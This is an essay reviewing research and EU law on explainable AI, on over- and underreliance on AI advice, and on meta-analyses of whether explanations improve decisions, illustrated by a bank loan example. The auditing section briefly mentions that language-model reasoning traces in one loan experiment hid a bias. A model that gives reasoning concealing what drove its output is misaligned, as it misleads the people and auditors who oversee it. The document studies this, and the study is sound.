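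A confidence score is an explanation in the broad sense, because it helps a user judge whether an output is right. Such scores therefore count mainly against the idea that an explanation must give the model's reasons.

### Premise 5: an explanation can do it

Explaining what caused an output is different from justifying it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper, compares a causal account of a neural network to a person explaining their answer by describing how their neurons fired. The loan officer could read every calculation behind the 23 per cent and still not know whether the applicant's debt is a good reason for refusal.

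Rudin objects to adding explanations to black boxes. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin prefers readable models, such as a list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences. This list predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in some US courts that may draw on more than 130 factors.

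Rudin rejects the common complaint that readable models are less accurate when the data has meaningful features, as criminal records and loan applications do, and Buijsman cites four studies that failed to find a clear trade-off. Images are a harder case, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors complain that review papers do not distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. The distinction matters here because Rudin agrees that people making high-stakes decisions should be able to see how a model works, but does not think that explanations added afterwards will show them.

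In experiments, common kinds of explanation often fail to improve people's decisions, and this is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the premise. Buijsman replies that participants also got no better at predicting what the system would do next, so the explanations had not made them understand it. He concludes that current methods leave the systems opaque, and that the experiments are weak evidence about the value of real understanding. This is a fair reply, because predicting outputs is a separate test of whether someone has understood a system. But it turns the premise into a claim about what good explanations would do, and gives users no assurance about the explanation they have.

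Some explanations can help. Suppose the applicant starts a new job next month that pays £46,000. The bank's counterfactual, that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, shows the officer that the refusal depends on an income figure that will soon be out of date. She can act on this without understanding how the model works, because she can compare the £45,000 with the new salary she already knows about.

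### Giving the AI a different role

Buijsman doubts that current systems can meet a strict requirement for explanations, but he does not want to ban them from high-stakes work. He proposes giving the AI a role in which the final decision does not depend on its output, so that a person can explain the decision without explaining the AI.

One of Buijsman's examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests hypotheses to consider and further tests to run, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then decides from the test results, which doctors know how to read. In a second example, a breast-screening procedure in Sweden, one radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flags a possible cancer, the patient goes for more tests. Buijsman reports that this saved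 a good deal of work and detected more cancers. In a third example, a health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help.

These arrangements weaken the link between output and decision but do not remove it. An employee who receives a claim knows that the system did not approve it, which is a hint. A doctor who follows the system's suggestions may never order a test that the system leaves out.

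### Reliance without a need for explanation

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Doshi-Velez and Kim list collision avoidance among the systems that work without human intervention, but the pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. They rely on the output completely, with hundreds of lives at stake. They get no explanation, and would have no time to read one because they must act within seconds.

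Pilots learn to follow their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller says the opposite. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the crew of a Russian airliner obeyed a controller who told them to descend, although their system was signaling them to climb. They collided with a cargo plane whose system had signaled its crew to descend, and 71 people died.

So relying on an output does not always create a need for explanation, even when the stakes are very high. The pilots are responsible for the flight and the system can be wrong, but they should not judge its instructions case by case. Engineers have tested it for this use, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, and the pilots seldom have better information. The loan officer, by contrast, has days to decide and may have information the model lacks, and the bank tested the model on past borrowers who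 may differ from the current applicant.

Long use does not guarantee that an instrument works for everyone. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger that estimates oxygen in the blood, is more likely to read too high on people with dark skin. Hospitals relied on the devices for decades before most doctors noticed the problem. Researchers exposed it by comparing the readings with blood samples, which supports Krishnan's point that outcome data can reveal a bias without an explanation. Nurses needed someone to run that comparison on all kinds of patients and tell them the result, rather than explain the optics behind each reading.

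### A need for explanation without reliance

People can also need an explanation of an output they never intend to act on. The developers who use LIME to find that a classifier depends on the word "Posting" want to know what is wrong with the classifier, and are not relying on its labels. Sometimes developers can identify a fault from the outputs alone. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and it is easy to guess that the moon's shape and colour caused the error. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose this way. Even when developers know the cause of a fault, they have few ways to fix it apart from retraining the model. Some newer techniques locate the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, but changing those parts can have unintended effects.

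Auditors can also check for bias without explanations by comparing a model's decisions across groups, but they have to choose the groups in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a system may have biases nobody considered beforehand, such as the gender bias researchers found in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language models use. An explanation might reveal such a bias to an auditor who was not looking for it, but it might also hide one, as most of the reasoning traces did in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Auditors would be wise to use both methods.

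Scientists may want to learn from a model without using its predictions at all. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the related example of an engineer who studies engine data to build a better car, not to predict engine failures. In such cases the explanation is almost the whole point, but it is easy to misread. Rudin notes that an explanation in this field describes how a model works, not how the world works. London describes a model that associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's records with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A researcher can learn from this what the model picked up, and perhaps find a question worth studying, but cannot conclude what causes patients to return.

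People who contest a decision have a different need. An applicant who thinks the bank has the wrong income on file only needs to see the data, but one who accepts the data and thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion needs to know the reasoning. Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation in the second case. He considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer that would let people propose an alternative decision rule and test it against the system's own. He objects that if nobody knows what rule an opaque system follows, it is hard to say how the alternative differs or why it is better.

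Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses think that people are owed explanations even if these don't improve outcomes. Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to navigate a system of rules and hold someone accountable for mistakes. Lazar (2024) argues that people who use AI systems to make decisions hold power over others and, in a democracy, must justify how they use it. Some of these demands can be met without explaining individual outputs. If the bank published the model's purpose, its error rates and how often appeals succeed, applicants could object to the system as a whole, but they could not use that information to show that the bank was wrong about them in particular.

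A person therefore does not have to rely on an output to need an explanation of it either. Often the need arises because someone else relies on the model. The applicant has something to contest because the bank relied on the estimate, and the developer looks for faults because somebody will rely on the model later. The scientist is the clearest exception, because a model can be worth explaining even if nobody ever acts on its outputs.

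### The overseer and the affected person in EU law

EU law gives different rights and duties to the person who oversees an AI system and the person its output affects. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the bank's model does. Others are products or parts of products, such as medical devices.

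Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the outputs correctly, and disregard or override them. The article mentions tools for interpreting outputs, but it does not require every output to come with an explanation.

Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets an affected person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to Buijsman's proposal, since the organisation has to explain the decision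 and not the model's internal workings. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, but not to critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only as products.

| Provision | Whom it serves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Not yet applicable. Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
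| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but may not reach systems already in use |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Applicable since 25 May 2018 |

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with most other duties for high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the reasons were delays to technical standards and in setting up national authorities. As the European Commission's page on Article 86 shows, that article is in a different part of the Act, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in *Article 113*.

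In practice, Article 86 may do very little for now. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed duties begin, the amended Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this also exempts the bank from Article 86 for any credit model it puts into service before December 2027 and does not significantly redesign. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, which adds to the doubt. But the amendment's preamble describes the exemption mainly as a way to keep existing products on the market without new requirements, so a court might decide that the exemption does not affect an individual's right to an explanation. In a commentary, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, predicted that Article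 86 would have limited impact for other reasons, including its overlap with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The GDPR is therefore the more useful law for the applicant today. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person generally has the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long argued over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding.

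The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, much like the counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

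The word "solely" still leaves a gap when a person makes the final decision. The Court narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. An applicant's right to an explanation can therefore depend on how heavily the lender relied on the score. The GDPR gives this right only to the applicant, not to the loan officer using the score.

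## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

The bank may still give its loan officer an explanation, hoping she will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. An experimenter can count both kinds of mistake, but must first decide what qualifies as a mistake.

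### Judging a choice by its outcome or by the odds

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two standards that the literature often mixes up. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted an output that turned out right or rejected one that turned out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted the output when the AI was more likely than they were to be right, and otherwise relied on their own judgement.

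Suppose two applicants have identical files, the model predicts that both will repay, and the officer accepts both predictions. One applicant repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, she relied appropriately on one prediction and overrelied on the other, even though nothing in the files distinguished them. She also cannot know which was which until the loans are repaid or in default. Fok and Weld give another example, in which a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. It is plainly sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but the outcome standard counts this as a mistake whenever the AI is wrong.

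The strategy standard avoids these problems, but the AI's chance of being right depends on what the person knows. An officer who knows only her own track record and the model's should always follow whichever has been right more often. She and the model then can't achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either does alone. To achieve it, she needs to know something about the case in front of her. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong. A person might also know that an AI's positive results are nearly always right, and check only the negative ones. An explanation could also provide such knowledge, though Fok and Weld think it rarely helps unless it lets the person verify the answer.

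The strategy standard is fairer to participants but harder to apply, because the experimenter has to estimate how likely an output was to be right given what the participant knew at the time, instead of just checking whether it was right.

Fok and Weld also show that two people can rely on an AI equally well and get very different results. Avery and Blake label images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Their AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them see perfectly when it is right. They accept its label in those cases and otherwise do the work themselves. If each is as accurate on the remaining images as on images in general, their expected scores are:

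- Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82
- Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

Fok and Weld use this case against the outcome standard, but it is an equally strong objection to the strategy standard, because both people also follow the best possible strategy. Reliance describes how someone uses the AI, while their final score also depends on their skill at the task. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to measure a human-AI team by its overall performance.

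### Counting changes of mind

If an officer's final answer matches a correct output, she may have followed the model or she may have reached the same answer without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and then let them change it. They leave out cases where the two answers agree, and measure two things in the rest:

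- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it in practice, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern a person could spot.

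The researchers tested the measures on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews per person so that it was wrong on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted using LIME. With the highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. So the highlights seem to have led people to accept more good advice without accepting noticeably more bad advice. This evidence is thin, because the rise only just reached statistical significance and the participants were right only about 55 per cent of the time on their own, where guessing would give 50.

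Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's also changes the task. People who have already answered may think harder about the case or stick to what they said. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their participants switched so rarely. An officer who sees the model's estimate as soon as she opens the file might follow it more often.

### A hundred loan applications

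Suppose the bank tests its officer on 100 old applications from people who got their loans, so it knows who repaid. For each application, she and the model each predict repayment or default.

| | Officer right at first | Officer wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 58 | 22 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 8 |

The officer gets 70 right on her own, and the model gets 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree in the 66 cases where both are right or both are wrong, and we can assume she keeps those answers. Her score then depends on the 34 cases where they disagree. If she picked the right answer in all of them, she would score 92.

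She takes the test under three conditions:

| What the officer sees | Switches to the model's right answer (out of 22) | Keeps her own right answer (out of 12) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output alone | 11 | 9 | 78 |
| The output and a persuasive explanation | 18 | 4 | 80 |
| The output and an explanation that exposes errors | 18 | 9 | 85 |

When the officer sees only the model's output, she does better than she would without it, but the bank would do better still by using the model alone.

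The persuasive explanation makes her follow the model more often, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. She gains seven correct decisions and loses five. A study that compared only these two conditions would report that the explanation raised accuracy from 78 to 80 per cent. But the model alone scores 80 per cent, so the bank could have matched that accuracy without the officer or the explanation.

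The explanation that exposes errors helps her accept good advice without making her accept more bad advice. Her score of 85 is higher than both the 70 she gets alone and the model's 80, so this is the only condition with complementary performance.

Schemmer and colleagues give a quick test for complementary performance. The person must keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they turn down right advice. The counts in the three conditions are 9 against 11, 4 against 4, and 9 against 4, so only the last passes. But passing this test only means that the team beats the AI. The team also beats the person alone only if the person switches to right advice more often than they give up a right answer. In the Schemmer experiment, the group without highlights finished at 53.9 per cent, which was better than the AI's 50 per cent but worse than the 55.5 per cent they had scored before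 seeing its advice.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as reliance that produces complementary performance. This is too strict for some uses of AI. Airline pilots who always follow their collision-avoidance system, as they should, can at best match its performance, so by this definition they never rely on it appropriately. It is clearer to treat reliance and complementary performance separately and study how they are connected. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) does this by examining the additional conditions under which appropriate reliance guarantees that people and AI do better together.

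Definitions of complementary performance differ too. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) contains a theorem that people who only choose between their own answer and the AI's cannot achieve it. The proof covers one case at a time, where choosing between two answers cannot produce one better than both. Total scores can still show complementary performance, as the officer's 85 does. The officer does better than the model overall because each of them is right in some cases where the other is wrong.

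### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

The officer's 78 could result from following the model too rarely or from following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these causes by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who, like them, must choose between the person's answer and the AI's.

They start with a person's reliance level, which is the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

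γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

They then calculate three scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. In the loan example it is 80.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. In each case, this decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right, given all the available information, and picks the likelier one.
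- The constrained benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to make experiments comparable. They also measure everything in payoffs, so a bank could count a bad loan as more costly than turning away a good applicant.

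In the loan example, suppose an ideal decision-maker can always tell whether the officer or the model is right, and scores 92. With the output alone, the officer follows the model in 14 of the 34 disagreements, 11 where it is right and 3 where it is wrong. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the model only 14 times would choose 14 of the 22 cases where it is right, and would score 58 + 14 + 12 = 84. The officer scores 78, losing 8 points by following the model too rarely and another 6 by picking the wrong cases.

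| What the officer sees | Times she follows the model (out of 34) | Best possible score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output alone | 14 | 84 | 78 | 8 | 6 |
| A persuasive explanation | 26 | 88 | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 21 | 91 | 85 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row, the officer improved from 78 to 85 because she followed the model in seven more disagreements and it was right in all seven. If those seven had been chosen at random, she would have gained less than one case on average. The whole improvement appears as a smaller reliance loss, even though it depended on which cases she followed the model in, and not only on how often she followed it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attempt to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

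A different way of splitting the problem makes this improvement easier to see. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, to separate a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general tendency to accept advice. The usual measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of right advice the person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong scores 0. Over the 34 disagreements, the officer scores 0.67 with the output alone, 0.48 with the persuasive explanation and 1.58 with the explanation that exposes errors. By this measure, persuasion made her slightly worse at judging the advice.

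Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. An overall accuracy figure would therefore do little to help, as with the payslips.

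The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementary performance. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing by using their answers in addition to the AI's. The participants' failure to beat the AI is therefore not evidence against the explanations they saw.

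These results depend on how the researchers estimate the benchmark. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases they scored it on, so it effectively knew the answers. This exaggerates how well a person could have done. If nothing in the loan files distinguishes the 12 cases where only the officer is right from the 22 where only the model is right, the best policy is always to follow the model, and the benchmark is 80, not 92. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

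### How much an explanation could add

For a person who already has all the model's inputs, an explanation contains no new information about the case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for explanations computed from the inputs and the output, such as feature importance. If *R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, then

*R*(inputs, output, explanation) = *R*(inputs, output).

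An ideal decision-maker could work out for themselves anything useful in the statement that existing debt raised the estimate by nine points. Such an explanation can therefore help only because real people do not make full use of the information in front of them. This is a weak argument against explanations, since the ideal decision-maker also knows how often every combination of inputs leads to default, and no loan officer does. An explanation can also prompt people to use what they know privately, as when the £45,000 counterfactual reminds the officer of the applicant's new job.

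The proof leads to a practical three-step test for explanations. Researchers first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the details of each case. If the gain is small, no explanation can help much. They then ask people to do the task without explanations and calculate how much useful information those people's decisions leave out. Finally, they show explanations to a randomly chosen group and measure how much its decisions improve.

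This method showed that people judging the hotel reviews had a lot to gain, because their own judgements contained little information about which reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the AI's prediction alone. Showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points, and highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so they probably worked by persuading people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. The real highlights may have done more than persuade people, but the margins of error for the real and random highlights overlap.

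In a second task, judging whether product reviews were positive or negative, no explanation raised accuracy by more than 1 point. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that researchers could have predicted this before running the experiment, because the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used in their own judgements.

### The lack of a common measure

The newest review of these measures, Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), covers 22 experiments. Ten measured reliance by whether a person's final answer matched the AI's output when it was right and differed when it was wrong, regardless of what the person first thought. Another ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured whether the AI influenced people in helpful or harmful ways.

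The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Here is how the officer who sees the output alone fares on three of them:

| What the experimenter divides by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's wrong outputs, or all its right ones | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| Cases where only the officer was right at first, or only the model | 3 of 12 (25%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| All disagreements | 3 of 34 (9%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |

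Overreliance is the officer's main problem under the measure in the top row. That measure includes the eight cases where she and the model made the same mistake independently, so the model did not mislead her in them. The other two rows exclude those cases, which makes underreliance the bigger problem. The framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues gives a single result by comparing how often she follows the model with how often an ideal decision-maker would. She follows it in 41 per cent of disagreements, below the ideal of 65 per cent, so she underrelies. A reader who sees that a study "found overreliance" therefore needs to know how the researchers counted it.

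The vocabulary is just as unsettled. Schemmer and colleagues use the term correct AI reliance for replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one. According to Raees and Papangelis, the same act is called "beneficial over-reliance" in the approach that looks at the technology's influence.

Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and most of the tasks had a fixed right answer that the person could accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no such answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which deals with language models, describes appropriate reliance as harder to measure than reliance, because researchers must also establish whether the advice was worth following. None of the ratios in the table can describe what the loan officer does if she asks a language model to draft a letter to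 the applicant, then keeps two paragraphs, rewrites a third and misses a mistake in the fourth.

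## Decision support and the measured effect of explanations

Most of what researchers know about explanations in decision support comes from one kind of experiment. They give people a case and an AI's advice on it, explain the advice to some of them, and count how many decisions each group gets right.

### The standard experiment

If the bank ran this experiment on its loan model, it would go through five steps:

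1. Choose old applications from people who got their loans.
2. Recruit participants, teach them the task and check that they have understood it.
3. Assign each participant at random to work alone, to see the model's prediction, or to see the prediction with an explanation.
4. Show everyone the same applications and ask them to predict repayment or default.
5. Compare how often each group was right.

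People who see explained predictions usually perform better than people who work alone, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Researchers can isolate the explanation's effect by comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones. Alufaisan and colleagues made both comparisons in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), using real-world data and asking people to choose between two answers. The predictions tended to help people, but the explanations added no particular benefit.

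The unexplained advice in these experiments often includes the model's confidence in its output. A confidence score is an explanation in the broad sense, so many of the experiments test whether giving reasons adds anything to the score.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI alone would have done better than the people and the AI together. In a study of income prediction, for example, people were right 65 per cent of the time alone and 73 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. An explanation could produce a gain like this just by persuading people to follow the AI's advice more often.

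Bansal and colleagues removed the AI's advantage by choosing questions on which it did about as well as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the admission questions. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent on the reviews, which they could not do by copying the AI.

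Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had identified as supporting the AI's answer or each of the two possible answers. Some participants instead saw phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. The researchers found no automatic method that could explain the admission questions well, so one of them wrote the explanations with help from a test-preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researcher wrote a supporting argument in the same style for every wrong answer. Participants could therefore see a well-made argument for a wrong recommendation.

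People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better on all three tasks than people or the AI did alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent, the AI alone 84 per cent, and people with the AI's help 89 per cent. When an explanation was added, they scored 88 per cent. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve people's results on any task, even when a person had written it.

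On beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. But people who saw only the confidence score had the same chance to learn this, so the suggestion doesn't account for the difference.

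The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their scores did not significantly improve, possibly because doubting the AI doesn't help people who can't solve the problem themselves. People still liked this version. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw it with the researcher's phrases said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

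### Showing people how a model works

The small effect of explanations added to a black box is consistent with Rudin's view that people should use models they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model of that kind in four experiments with 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predictions.

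In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predictions unchanged.

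The researchers showed participants two unusual apartments last. One of them, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, yet their estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction than those of participants who didn't see the weights. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

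The later experiments suggest why showing the weights did harm. In the third, participants made their own estimates before learning about the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, showing the weights did almost no harm among participants who also saw a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had overloaded people, so they overlooked the odd layout.

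An estate agent might not need the note, but the result suggests that the bank could easily try warning its loan officer when an applicant is unlike the people in the model's training data. This warning could be more useful to her than a list of weights.

### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different scores, researchers first put the results on a common scale:

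*g* = (average score with help − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

They also apply a correction for small samples. For a sense of scale, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices in which the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. In that experiment, a *g* of 0.5 would mean a difference of nearly 6 points, and a *g* of 0.1 about 1 point.

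An early meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that people did better with explained AI than without AI, but that explanations made no detectable difference compared with AI predictions alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (an effect size of 0.23 in the other direction). The gain over people alone may be overestimated, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published.

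In the 2024 data, the gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. These figures come from different experiments on different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison within one experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the type of task, the division of labour, and how well the person and the AI each perform alone.

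Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, directly compared AI support with and without explanations. The analysis covers 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues had, and is limited to classification tasks. People performed better with explained AI than with no AI, with an effect size of 0.52. The effect size was only 0.09 when explained AI was compared with AI without explanations, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.16.

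Even 0.09 may overstate the gain from explanations. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers excluded many participants from the analysis or did not describe how they assigned people to groups. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant.

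The small average does not seem to hide large successes and large failures. Most of the variation came from five of the 68 estimates. When Haag removed them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining estimates differed little more than chance would predict. The gain was 0.11 for feature-importance explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

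These older experiments mostly used AI that sorted cases or predicted numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation.

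This is the most favourable result for explanations in the four analyses, but it is hard to interpret because it again compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

| Analysis | Gain over no AI | Gain over AI without explanations |
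|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Positive | None detected |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | No direct test |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.09, or 0.05 in the most reliable studies |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | No direct test |

### Learning whether the advice was right

Most participants in these experiments never learn whether they were right, unlike a loan officer, who eventually finds out which applicants repaid. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 had a condition with outcome feedback, where participants were told the correct answer after each case.

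Feedback could well affect how users respond to explanations. The system described earlier highlights random punctuation whenever its output is wrong. Users could learn to distrust those outputs, but only if somebody told them which outputs were wrong.

The reanalysis fits this idea. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback they fell short of it by 0.31. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

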